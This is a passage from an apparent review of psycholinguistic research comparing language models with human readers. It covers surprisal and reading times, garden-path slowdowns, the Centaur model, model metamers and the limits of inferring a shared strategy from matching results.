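Long words and rare words take longer to read in any context, so researchers need to know what surprisal adds. They fit a regression, a formula that predicts each reading time from a weighted sum of the word's properties:

reading time = c₀ + c₁ × length + c₂ × frequency + c₃ × surprisal + error

They fit it once without surprisal, as a baseline, and once with it. Most studies also include the same properties of the previous word or two, to allow for spillover. The standard score is the gain in log-likelihood:

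gain = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood of the baseline

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded times. Suppose someone spends 350 ms on a word. The baseline predicts 300 ms, the formula with surprisal predicts 320 ms, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 ms. Apart from a constant that cancels when the two are subtracted, the log-likelihood is −50²/(2 × 100²) = −0.125 for the baseline and −30²/(2 × 100²) = −0.045 with surprisal. The gain for this word is the difference, 0.08, and researchers sum or average the gains over all the words.

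The total grows with the number of recorded times, so researchers can compare models on one set of readings but not across sets of different sizes. The regression also fits c₃, the number of milliseconds per bit, separately for each model. If a model's surprisals were all halved, c₃ would double and the gain would stay the same.

Surprisal has improved predictions of reading times in many languages, but word frequency is also a strong predictor. Hopton and colleagues used eye-tracking data in 11 languages and found that frequency predicted gaze duration better than surprisal did. Earlier studies had reported the same, but they took surprisal from a language model and frequency from a separate word count. Hopton and colleagues estimated both from one multilingual model.

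A word's frequency doesn't depend on context, so if the baseline leaves it out, part of surprisal's apparent success in predicting reading times might have nothing to do with readers predicting the next word. The source of the frequencies also affects the results. After "The soup was seasoned with", both "salt" and "coriander" are more probable than usual. With frequencies from a standard database, the context lowers their surprisal by almost the same amount, 11.7 for "salt" and 11.5 for "coriander". With the model's own frequencies, the reductions are 16.7 and 22.9, and reductions calculated this way predicted gaze durations significantly better.

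### Why larger models predict reading worse

Until about 2020, studies mostly found that the better a model predicted text, the better its surprisal predicted reading times. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found the opposite among larger models. It tested 17 transformers from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories in a self-paced task, and from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. In every family and on both sets of reading times, surprisal from the smallest model improved predictions the most, and each larger model improved them less.

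The extra errors were mainly on nouns and adjectives, especially names. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a probability close to 1, but names usually slow people down. On these kinds of word, the largest models' average surprisal was typically over 2 bits lower than the smallest models', and the predicted reading times were too short. Because the larger models had lower surprisals overall, the regression fitted a higher number of milliseconds per bit. It then predicted times that were too long for words like "could" and "and", which had about the same surprisal in large and small models.

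Oh and Schuler suggest that larger models memorise more sequences because they train on more text than anyone could read. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied model size and the amount of training separately. Most models of current design predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and got worse with further training. Oh concluded that the amount of training text was mainly responsible for the poorer predictions. Two billion tokens is still more than ten times the 100 million words in BabyLM, a collection of text designed to approximate what a child hears and reads before adulthood.

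*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the effect of model size also depends on the reading material. Zhu, Xu and colleagues trained five Chinese models on the same 30 billion tokens and compared them with three sets of eye-tracking data. Surprisal improved the predictions in all three sets, although two earlier studies had found no reliable effect of surprisal on reading in Chinese. The table shows the gain for total reading time late in training.

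| Material | Readers | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 30 | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 98 | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 39 | 100 | 100 | 28 |

The largest model was best for the novel and worst for the encyclopedia-style passages. Zhu and colleagues tested the idea that reading times mostly reflect how common short word sequences are, and that models move away from these statistics as they train. In the largest model, surprisal moved away from the statistics of three-word sequences by the same amount for the novel and the news reports. But the gain for total reading time fell only 3% from its peak for the novel, compared with 24% for the news, so the idea cannot explain the whole difference. The kind of text may matter, since the novel was the only story, but one novel is not enough to show this.

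English has exceptions too. Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, found that the second-smallest GPT-2 consistently predicted eye-tracking data from 180 people better than the smallest did.

### Limiting a model's memory

Unlike transformers, people forget earlier words. Several studies had reported that weakening a model's access to distant words made its surprisal fit reading times better. *Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more broadly by training small transformers of two sizes on three collections of text and comparing their surprisal with six sets of English reading times.

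One kind of limit reduced the influence of earlier words in proportion to their distance. Another restricted each layer to a fixed window of the last two, three or five tokens. Two others depended on the content of the words in between, as in theories where similar words interfere with one another in memory. One of these content-based limits ranked first in five of the six training settings, but no limit improved the predictions significantly over an ordinary transformer. The fixed windows made the predictions significantly worse in all six settings.

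Kajikawa and colleagues instead varied how much text they gave GPT-2, from one token to 1,023. On most of their data, the fit had a small peak at about two to four tokens, then fell before rising to its highest level at about 500 to 1,000. When they replaced repeated mentions of people and things with pronouns, long contexts lost 20% to 40% of their advantage. This suggests that readers use information about who and what a text mentioned much earlier, even though a short memory for words may be part of what makes people different from transformers.

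### Predicting garden-path slowdowns

The log-likelihood gain comes from a regression in which the number of milliseconds per bit of surprisal is fitted to the reading times. Surprisal theory makes a stricter prediction, that each bit adds the same amount of reading time in every kind of sentence. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, used this to predict the size of garden-path slowdowns. They estimated the number of milliseconds per bit from ordinary sentences, then multiplied it by the extra surprisal of the word that rules out the reader's first interpretation. The models correctly predicted that people would slow down, but greatly underestimated by how much.

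Huang and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with self-paced reading data from 2,000 people. Their experiment mixed garden-path sentences with ordinary ones, so the same readers supplied both the conversion rate and the slowdowns. It used three types of garden path. The words or comma in brackets remove the ambiguity, and "remained" rules out the first reading.

- The girl (who was) fed the lamb remained calm.
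- The girl found (that) the lamb remained calm.
- When the girl attacked(,) the lamb remained calm.

In the first type, people spent over 300 ms longer on "remained" and the next two words when "who was" was missing. *Why are language models less surprised than humans* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives a simplified version of the calculation. The surprisal of those three words in GPT-2 was about 4 bits higher without "who was", and in ordinary sentences each bit added about 2 ms to reading time. The predicted slowdown is 4 × 2 = 8 ms, nearly 40 times smaller than the one observed.

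Changing the conversion rate slightly would not account for the slowdown. At 2 ms per bit, a slowdown of 300 ms requires 150 extra bits. Leaving out "who was" would therefore have to make the words where readers slow down about 10⁴⁵ times less probable, but in GPT-2 it made them 16 times less probable.

The predicted order of difficulty was also wrong. In people, the slowdown on the word after "remained" was largest for the "fed" type, followed by "attacked" and then "found". When Yoshida and colleagues reanalysed these data, all three sizes of GPT-2 they tested predicted the largest slowdown for "attacked".

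Part of the problem could be that surprisal mixes surprise about a word with surprise about its grammatical role. For example, "remained" might be a fairly ordinary word in an unexpected grammatical position. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) therefore added a separate measure of how unexpected the grammar was. This typically increased the predicted slowdowns, but they were still far smaller than people's.

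### Why a good average can hide the failure

Garden paths are rare in ordinary text, so failing to predict the delays they cause barely changes a formula's average error. Suppose a formula's errors have a standard deviation of 100 ms, giving a mean squared error of 10,000. If it also misses a 100 ms delay at one word in every thousand, the mean squared error rises by about 10, or 0.1%. Researchers who looked only at the overall fit would probably not notice the difference.

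### Keeping fewer readings open

One possible explanation is that models keep track of more interpretations of a sentence than people can. A reader who has decided that the girl fed the lamb cannot fit "remained" into the sentence, while a reader who still considers it possible that the girl was the one being fed should find the word much less surprising.

Suppose "remained" has a probability of 0.0001 on the wrong reading and 0.05 on the right one. If a model gives the right reading a 10% chance, the word's total probability is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0051, which is a surprisal of 7.6 bits. If the model drops the right reading, the probability falls to 0.0001 and the surprisal rises to 13.3 bits.

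Timkey and colleagues tested this explanation in May 2026. Researchers cannot simply set the number of readings in GPT-2, which has no explicit record of sentence structure, although some have begun to trace the circuits involved. Timkey and colleagues instead used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict words and sentence structure together. Each prediction depends on a parse, a particular analysis of the words so far. A program keeps the *k* most probable parses and combines their predictions:

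P(next word) = sum over the *k* parses of P(next word | parse) × P(parse)

They trained 20 of these networks, using two collections of text, two ways of building up the structure and five random seeds for each combination. They tested each with 12 values of *k* from 1 to 1,000, on the garden-path sentences from the 2024 experiment. Even with 1,000 parses, the right reading was often missing, so they added two conditions to find the limits of the effect:

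- In the forced garden path condition, they removed every parse with the right reading before "remained" appeared.
- In the fully parallel condition, they made sure that at least one parse with the right reading was present.

Keeping fewer parses increased the extra surprisal in garden-path sentences, which was generally largest when *k*, the number of parses kept, was between 2 and 10. It was smallest with only one parse, because the networks then analysed even the unambiguous sentences so badly that "remained" was about equally surprising in both versions. Forcing the networks to start with the wrong reading also produced larger effects than guaranteeing them the right one.

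But the predicted slowdowns were far too small in every condition. With the right reading removed, "remained" is ungrammatical on the reading that is left, yet the networks still gave it too high a probability. A different way of choosing which parses to keep would not solve this.

The best number of parses, *k*, also depended on the test. The fit to ordinary reading times improved as *k* grew, but little beyond about 25, while garden-path effects were largest at smaller values. If people have a fixed limit on how many parses they can hold, the same value should suit both kinds of sentence.

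Timkey and colleagues conclude that the theory needs a further process, such as reanalysis, in which readers notice that their interpretation of the sentence has failed and build another. This would take time that the word's probability does not reflect. They cite their earlier eye-tracking study, in which surprisal could account for the slowdown when readers did not go back to reread, but greatly underpredicted how often they went back. The parse experiment rules out only one explanation, and only for one type of network. People might still find "remained" far less probable than any of these networks did.

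### The defenders' reply

Yoshida and colleagues accept that existing models underpredict the slowdowns, but argue that this may be because the models' probabilities differ from people's. To show that a language model could have probabilities that predict the slowdowns, they fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on the reading times from the 2024 experiment.

At each training step, a regression estimated the milliseconds of reading time per bit of surprisal from words outside the critical part of the sentence. Training then adjusted the network to reduce the error in its predicted reading times, including those for the critical words. In early attempts, training lowered the surprisal of the other words, which raised the number of milliseconds per bit and inflated the predicted slowdowns. Yoshida and colleagues added a penalty to prevent this. They tested each network on new sentences whose ambiguous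 verbs and critical words did not appear in the training sentences.

The smallest GPT-2 gave the best results. The table shows how much of the human slowdown it predicted on the word after "remained".

| Type of sentence | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on all three types | Fine-tuned on this type only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The girl fed the lamb…" | 7% | 73% | 67% |
| "The girl found the lamb…" | 19% | 83% | 73% |
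| "When the girl attacked the lamb…" | 15% | 73% | 54% |

The predicted order of difficulty now matched people's. Fine-tuning on one type also helped with the others. A network fine-tuned only on the "fed" type predicted a slowdown of 51.5 ms for the "found" type, up from 9.6 ms, so it had not just learned one construction. Fine-tuning on all three types also improved the fit to three sets of ordinary reading times.

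Yoshida and colleagues also tried this method on a slowdown that most researchers attribute to memory, because its success would mean little if it could reproduce any slowdown. People spend longer on "attacked" in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator", probably because they have to recall "the reporter" from further back. Surprisal theory predicts the opposite, since a verb is more expected after "the senator". After fine-tuning, the best network predicted only 22% of the human difference, and the fit to ordinary reading times mostly got worse. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because this test left out the terms for spillover.

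The experiment shows that a language model's surprisal can explain most of a garden-path slowdown. It is much weaker evidence that people's predictions work the same way, because the network was fine-tuned on the kind of reading times it was meant to explain and became worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty, rose from 53 to 80 on one set of stories. If people do reanalyse garden-path sentences, fine-tuning may have taught the network to give low probabilities to the words where reanalysis slows them down. Yoshida and colleagues agree that their result does not rule out reanalysis.

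They also see a problem with surprisal theory, which they support. It holds that some set of probabilities predicts reading effort, but does not specify where those probabilities must come from. If researchers can train a model any way they like, they may always find a set that fits, and then no experiment could refute the theory.

Yoshida and colleagues suggest two ways to make surprisal theory testable. The first is to claim that readers really do hold several parses in mind with different probabilities, and to look for evidence of this in the brain. If so, readers would already have the right parse and would not need to build it afterwards, so surprisal theory and reanalysis could not both be right. The second is to restrict the training data, for example to natural text in the amount a person might encounter. Half of the networks in the parse experiment had trained on BabyLM, which roughly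 meets that condition, and their predicted slowdowns were still far too small.

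## Why a match does not by itself show the same strategy

Yoshida and colleagues got GPT-2 to predict most of the garden-path slowdown, but they did not conclude that it reads as people do. Researchers are not always so careful. The argument they are tempted to make runs like this:

1. A system with the human strategy would show this pattern.
2. The model shows this pattern.
3. So the model has the human strategy.

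Matching results do not prove that a model and people use the same strategy, because a system with a different strategy might show the same pattern. Logicians call the mistake of inferring a shared strategy from the match alone affirming the consequent. Rain makes a street wet, but a wet street does not prove that it has rained, since someone may have washed it.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that research comparing networks with minds and brains often depends on this inference without stating it. They give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and show the same time, although one is clockwork and the other is digital. Opening one would not reveal how the other works. They also quote Massaro, who had run the experiment on hearing "r" after "t". He warned in 1988 that a single network can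 reproduce results that point to mutually exclusive psychological processes.

### How much a match is worth

A wet street is still some evidence of rain, and a match is some evidence of a shared strategy. Its weight is the likelihood ratio:

P(match if the strategy is the same) / P(match if the strategy is different)

Suppose a network with the human strategy would match people 90% of the time, allowing for noise. If networks with other strategies would match people 70% of the time, a match is about 1.3 times as likely with the human strategy as with another (0.9/0.7). If they would match only 5% of the time, it is 18 times as likely (0.9/0.05).

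Multiplying the odds before the experiment by the ratio gives the odds after it. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of a shared strategy (odds of 1 to 9) should raise that to 12.5% after the weaker match and 67% after the stronger one.

Several weak matches can together provide strong evidence, because the ratios of independent results multiply. About a dozen independent matches with a ratio of 1.3 would equal one with a ratio of 18. But matches often share a cause. If shuffling and reversing speech both do harm by destroying the same information, matching people on both is weaker evidence than two independent matches.

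The denominator, the probability of a match if the model does not use the human strategy, is the harder one to estimate because it covers every other strategy. Researchers can get some idea of it by testing systems known to work differently from people. Shah and colleagues recommend comparing language models with simpler statistical models, such as those based on counts of short word sequences. If the simpler models also produce the human pattern, the pattern is poor evidence that a language model is doing anything more sophisticated.

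### Two models that agree with each other

Two language models can also agree closely while differing internally. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared the smallest GPT-2 with Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size that also predicts the next word, on the 3,085 sentence openings that people had completed. The final probabilities the two models gave to people's answers correlated at 0.92 with each other. Neither model's correlation with how often people gave each answer was above about 0.45.

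They then applied each model's output component to its earlier layers, as de Heer Kloots and Zuidema had done with speech. The probabilities of people's answers rose gradually from layer to layer in Pythia but changed sharply just before the output in GPT-2. The early predictions also differed. After a sentence about Easter Island that broke off at "the effects of", an early layer of Pythia favoured strings of brackets, while GPT-2's first layer already favoured words such as "the" and "an".

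Some of this difference may come from the method. GPT-2 uses one table of numbers both to read words in and to turn its results back into words, whereas Pythia uses a separate table for each. Pythia's early layers may therefore contain information in a form that its output component cannot decode. The two models also share much, including their basic design and training task. But a correlation of 0.92 did not reveal their differences, and matches between models and people are usually much weaker.

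### A curve that any good recogniser would show

Adolfi and colleagues raise the possibility that, in their own results with distorted speech, the signal itself forces every competent system into the same pattern. They compare the signal to a picture whose content lies in a few places on the canvas. Damaging those places would make the picture harder for any system to recognise, so quite different systems could produce the same complicated curve.

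However, a task can also force systems to share a strategy. If only one method of recognising speech worked well, every good recogniser would use it. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a shared strategy is more plausible for a task with many constraints than for a simple one, which many methods could solve.

To check whether the signal is responsible for a match, researchers can test systems with very different designs. An LSTM, a convolutional network and two transformers all showed the human pattern for shuffled and reversed speech, so we cannot use the pattern to tell which design is closest to people. Rearranging the information is more useful than removing it. Repackaging rearranges speech in time without destroying any more of it, which is one reason the networks' failure to recover on repackaged speech is more informative than their successes elsewhere.

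### Training on human answers

A model can also match people because it learned from their answers. The largest example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making rather than language. Each record describes the task and lists one person's choices in order, and Centaur learned to predict those choices. It predicted them better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments, according to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique of the work.

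Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, point out that a good fit is unsurprising when a model was trained to achieve it. They also tried other language models on one of the experiments, in which people make two linked choices to earn a reward. These models had no training on the task and received only information about its structure, but for some of them the difference from Centaur's fit was not statistically significant. This makes Centaur's fit look less special, but it does not show that the other models used a different strategy from Centaur's, since all of them, like Centaur, were language models.

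Centaur's results are evidence that it did more than memorise. It predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data, and it also worked with new cover stories, altered tasks and some new subject areas. Shah and colleagues cite Centaur as an example of the broad coverage that makes a chance match less likely.

Centaur's makers also tested it on simple economic games. In an earlier study, people could predict the moves of human players but struggled with artificial players whose moves had similar statistics. Centaur correctly predicted 64% of the human moves and 35% of the artificial ones. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must therefore have picked up something important about human cognition. But a model trained on millions of human choices should predict human players better than artificial ones, whatever its strategy.

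Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks that Centaur fitted best and removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than psychological models designed for those tasks. Given only the list of earlier choices, it did so on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat a choice or switch. Its predictions were still best with the real instructions, so the instructions do affect them. Repeating choices is also part of human behaviour, but a model can predict it without doing the task.

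Musslick (2025) makes a related distinction between predicting a person's next choice from the earlier ones and producing a whole plausible sequence on its own. A model can do the first but not the second. Centaur's makers also ran it on its own in some experiments and report human-like behaviour.

Jeffrey Bowers, who also worked on the distorted-speech experiments, and colleagues gave Centaur some simpler tests. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, compared with about seven for most people, and could be prompted to give reaction times of 1 millisecond. Neither result measures quite what it would in a person, because the digits probably stayed in the model's input and a reaction time that a model writes down is not a measurement of its speed. But the results do count against the claim by Binz and colleagues that Centaur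 can simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words.

A fairer test of a model trained on human data uses a change that was missing from the training data but has a known effect on people. Yoshida and colleagues did something like this when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on one type of garden-path sentence and tested it on others.

### Published test items

Psycholinguists publish their test sentences, often with an explanation of how people respond to them. Language models are trained on text from the internet, which may include these papers. A model asked about "The key to the cabinets are rusty" could repeat a published finding instead of processing the sentence.

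The effect of such leaks depends on the measurement. They could make a prompted answer look more human, because the training text includes the human result. But they could also hide a human-like difficulty, because a model that has memorised a garden-path sentence will assign lower surprisal to its critical word. Von der Malsburg and Padó raise a different problem, which is that a model could learn agreement errors from ordinary careless writing.

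The simplest way to check for memorisation is to test the model on new sentences with the same structure. If it shows the human pattern only on the published sentences, it has probably memorised something from its training text. Researchers can also search that text, but only if the developer has released it. Futrell and Mahowald name Pythia and OLMo as models whose training is fully open. For closed commercial models, outsiders have to rely on new sentences.

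### Choosing the linking hypothesis afterwards

Researchers who try many ways of comparing a model with people are likely to find one that works. Suppose a network has 12 layers and there are three ways to measure distance between patterns of activity, which makes 36 possible comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of looking human by accident, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one does is

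1 − 0.95³⁶ = 0.84

A single comparison chosen in advance could have had a likelihood ratio of 18, but the ratio for the best of 36 comparisons is at most 1/0.84, or about 1.2. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real chance of an accidental match is below 84%, but it is still well above 5%.

Shah and colleagues warn that a strong fit under one linking hypothesis may weaken or vanish under another. In the Mandarin tone experiment, for example, probes detected some compensation for the preceding tone in a network trained without transcripts, but a direct comparison of the network's activity showed none. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend trying several linking hypotheses and looking for results that hold across them. Researchers can also state their choice in advance, or choose a layer using half the items and test it on the other half.

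Even a linking hypothesis chosen in advance can be too easy to satisfy. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues describe an error in Natural Stories, a collection of self-paced reading times that Oh and Schuler, among many others, used to test surprisal. The original release was misaligned by one word, so each reading time was paired with a neighbouring word. Surprisal predicted the times anyway. Spillover may explain this, but Buxó-Lugo and colleagues argue that the result should worry anyone who takes surprisal to measure the effort of reading a particular word.

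### What behaviour can reveal about processing

Several critics think better matches will not solve the problem. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that successful prediction is not explanation, and that even a model that behaved like a person under unusual conditions might teach psychologists nothing about why people behave that way. It also objects that nobody had put Centaur through severe tests, which have a low denominator in the likelihood ratio because a model would probably fail them if the claim about it were false.

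Bowers and colleagues had made a similar case about networks as models of human vision and recommended testing specific psychological hypotheses. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) replied that large networks have the advantage of letting researchers study the mind's many representations and processes together, without giving up on individual effects.

Futrell and Mahowald answer three critics who accept that language models are impressive but doubt that they reveal how people process language. Resnik imagines aliens who learned to produce language by reading everything ever written, and asks why the mechanisms in their brains should correspond to ours. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Resnik also thinks that language, unlike object recognition, consists of very distinct subproblems, so there is less reason to expect every successful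 system to solve it the same way. Nair and Phillips think models are useful for estimating how difficult a piece of language is, but they regard this as a separate project from working out the mental computations at each step of understanding a sentence.

In reply, Futrell and Mahowald propose treating language models as model systems. A model system can be useful without sharing the human strategy, because it shows one way of solving a problem and researchers can then test whether people solve it that way. They mention networks that learned to turn statements into questions by a rule based on word order. Networks trained on the same data with a different objective learned a rule based on sentence structure, which suggests a way that learners could acquire such a rule. The Italian agreement experiment used a network in much the same way. Researchers drew two predictions about people from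 the network's number units, and one of them failed.

They add that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from studying sharks, even if the mechanisms turned out to differ. The comparison would lead them to ask what catching prey requires, and whether the two mechanisms correspond at some more abstract level. The two clocks correspond in this way because both keep time by counting a regular beat. A clockwork clock counts the swings of a pendulum or wheel, and a digital one usually counts the vibrations of a crystal. Whether two clocks, or a network and a person, share a strategy depends on how much detail the description of the strategy includes.

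Futrell and Mahowald expect networks and people to converge on similar mechanisms to some extent. They point to parallels between networks and the visual system, and to evidence that people process sounds, grammar and meaning together rather than separately. These findings are a reason to consider a shared strategy more likely from the outset, but they don't make any particular match stronger evidence of one. Futrell and Mahowald agree that convergence should be tested.

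### When the model does not match

The reverse argument, from a mismatch to a different strategy, is logically valid. If a system with the human strategy would show a pattern and the model does not, the model lacks that strategy. Guest and Martin complain that researchers seldom draw this conclusion. When a tiny change to a photograph makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon, researchers usually suggest improving the network but still hold that it resembles human vision. They then treat matches as evidence for the resemblance without treating mismatches as evidence against it.

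However, a system with the human strategy may not show the pattern if the test suits it poorly. With the figures used for the stronger match, a mismatch has a probability of 0.1 if the strategy is the same and 0.95 if it is different. The ratio of these probabilities is about 0.1, which is strong evidence against a shared strategy. But if a badly adapted test gives a model with the human strategy only a 40% chance of showing the pattern, the ratio rises to 0.6/0.95, or 0.63, and the mismatch is only weak evidence against a shared strategy.

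In one test that Futrell and Mahowald consider unfair, models were told to pretend that "glart" was both a name for alien creatures and a word for pleasing someone, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, were not sure how to answer. They admit to choosing an unusually fanciful item, but many people would presumably fail it too.

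A mismatch may also result from one feature of a particular model. Pinker and Prince spent much of their critique of the past-tense network on its unusual way of representing sounds in groups of three. The criticism was fair, but later networks did not need that representation, so the flaw was not a weakness of neural networks in general.

The failure on repackaged speech is harder to dismiss, because people benefit from the silences without special training. Whatever its cause, the failure is good evidence that the four recognisers did not use the human strategy.

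## Tests that separate a shared strategy from matching outputs

A match is stronger evidence of a shared strategy when a system with a different strategy would probably have failed the test. Tests that use ordinary sentences rarely meet this condition, because very different models tend to agree about such sentences. Researchers can instead choose sentences on which models disagree, or make sounds that a network cannot tell apart and play them to people. They can also compare networks that differ in only one respect, or change a network's internal activity and see what happens to its output.

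### Sentences that divide the models

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements*, asked 100 people which of two eight-word sentences they would be more likely to come across. They compared the answers with the probabilities that nine language models assigned to the sentences. Five were transformers: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a later version of BERT), ELECTRA and XLM. Two were recurrent networks, an LSTM and a simpler one, and two relied on counts of two- or three-word sequences.

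The models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices on pairs drawn at random from Reddit comments. Even the model that counted word pairs did quite well.

Golan and colleagues then searched for pairs on which two models disagreed, such as this one:

*Rust is generally caused by salt and sand.*

*Where is Vernon Roche when you need him.*

GPT-2 gave the second sentence a much higher probability than the first, while ELECTRA scored the first higher. All ten people who saw the pair chose the first. Vernon Roche is a character in the *Witcher* games, so GPT-2 may have learned the name from its training text, as large models learn that "Presley" follows "Elvis".

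They also wrote a program to make new sentences. It started with a real one and replaced one word at a time, looking for the sentence s that would

minimise log P_A(s) while keeping log P_B(s) ≥ log P_B(original)

where A and B are two models. From "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", the program produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". GPT-2 found this much less probable than the original, but ELECTRA found it at least as probable. Swapping the models' roles produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling". The two models necessarily disagree about which of the new sentences is more probable.

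When two models prefer different sentences in a pair, a person's choice agrees with exactly one of them, so the scores of all nine models average 50%. GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA did significantly better than the other six. The simpler recurrent network and the two counting models scored far below 50%. Each model was tested on 80 of these pairs and 90 random ones, so the clearer ranking from these pairs came from the choice of sentences, not from extra data.

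Across all trials, GPT-2 matched people best, followed by RoBERTa, ELECTRA, BERT, XLM, the LSTM, the simpler recurrent network, and the models that counted three-word and two-word sequences. All nine models were significantly below the noise ceiling, which Golan and colleagues estimated by predicting each person's choices from those of the nine other people who saw the same pairs.

Models and people differed most clearly when people chose between a real sentence and an altered version that a model had rated at least as probable. People usually preferred the real one, and every model scored below chance at predicting their choices. Disagreement among people cannot explain this, because at least nine out of ten people agreed on 67.6% of these pairs.

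The ranking shows only that GPT-2 was closer to people than eight other models, none designed after 2020. It doesn't show why. RoBERTa did better than BERT, which had an extra training task besides word prediction, so Golan and colleagues suggest that training only on word prediction brings models closer to people. But RoBERTa also trained on about ten times as much text. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control the training data, so differences in the text could explain some of the results.

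### Sounds that a network cannot tell apart

To recognise speech, a listener has to ignore some differences between sounds, such as the difference between a man and a child saying "cat". A network that uses the human strategy should ignore the same differences people do.

Psychologists use the word *metamers* for stimuli that differ physically but seem identical to an observer. A mixture of red and green light, for example, can look the same as pure yellow light. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They measured the activity that a spoken word produced at one stage of a network. Then, without changing the network, they gradually altered random noise until the noise produced almost the same activity at that stage.

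Suppose one stage of the network adds two numbers. It gives 8 for 3 and 5, and also for 1 and 7. The later stages receive only the 8, so they process both pairs identically. In the same way, once the altered noise matches the word at one stage, it matches at every later stage, and the network recognises it as that word. If people ignore the same differences as the network, they should also hear the word.

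Feather and colleagues tested this with two networks trained to recognise words, each with a simulated inner ear at the front. Twenty people listened to two-second clips and picked the word spoken in the middle of each from 793 options. The networks recognised metamers from every stage, as intended. People recognised far fewer of the metamers made from late stages, many of which sounded like noise.

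Other networks tended to recognise the same metamers that people did, so much of the mismatch seems to come from quirks of individual networks. People might have quirks too, but nobody can make metamers for a person, because this would require detailed access to the brain's activity. Feather and colleagues doubt that the networks' quirks are unavoidable, since some changes to training reduced them.

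Metamers also revealed differences that a common test of brain similarity missed. How well a network's best stage predicted responses across the auditory cortex was almost uncorrelated with how recognisable its metamers were, with a correlation of −0.06.

Failing the metamer test is strong evidence that a network does not recognise words as people do, but passing it reveals little. A network that just copied its input would pass, because its metamers would be identical to the original recordings.

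### Networks that differ in one respect

To find out what made the metamers unrecognisable, Feather and colleagues changed the network's training. In one version, they added tiny disturbances to the sounds, each designed to make the network choose the wrong word. This usually made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though those from late stages remained much harder to recognise than natural speech. Random disturbances of the same size did not have the same benefit, so the improvement depended on choosing disturbances that would cause errors.

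In vision, networks trained without labels produced late-stage metamers that were about as unrecognisable as those from networks trained with labels, so labels are unlikely to be the main cause of the mismatch. The untrained networks in the experiment on "r" after "t" were also used to test a possible cause.

Comparisons between network designs are harder to interpret. *Human Sentence Processing* (2020) compared transformers with GRUs, which are recurrent networks similar to LSTMs. The transformers better explained self-paced reading times and EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. The paper presented this as evidence for cue-based retrieval, the memory theory behind one explanation of agreement errors.

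*Revenge of the Fallen* (2024) reports that newer recurrent networks match transformers at predicting measures of human comprehension, so the transformers' earlier advantage may have come from the particular networks compared and not from recurrence itself. Researchers could also have explained an advantage for recurrent networks, because these networks update a running record as each word arrives, which many psychologists think people do too. A comparison is a weak test of how people read if either outcome fits a plausible theory.

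In a more controlled experiment, *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* compared transformers that differed only in whether their memory faded, trained on a realistic amount of text for a child. Fading memory helped them learn language, including grammar, but made their surprisal worse at predicting reading times. Existing explanations of why better language models can predict reading worse did not account for this result. The memory limits that Bu and colleagues tested had not helped either. Making one part of a network more human-like does not necessarily make its output more human-like.

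Even a well-controlled comparison shows only what a signature depends on in networks. People may produce the same signature for another reason.

### Changing a network's internal activity

Researchers test whether a network uses the information a probe finds in it by changing the activity of one component while the network processes a sentence. If the output changes as predicted, the component helps produce the output. Researchers also make similar changes to randomly chosen components for comparison, since any disturbance might alter the output.

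Lakretz and colleagues tested number units by switching them off, and Pouw and colleagues used a swap to find the sound that made a network change "thim" to "thin". Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, did something similar with garden-path sentences. They focused on the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, and gave it openings such as:

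*After the politician signed the bill*

A comma fits the reading in which the politician signed the bill, while "was" fits the reading in which "the bill" begins the main clause. Pythia gave the comma a higher probability, so its predictions favoured the reading that usually misleads people.

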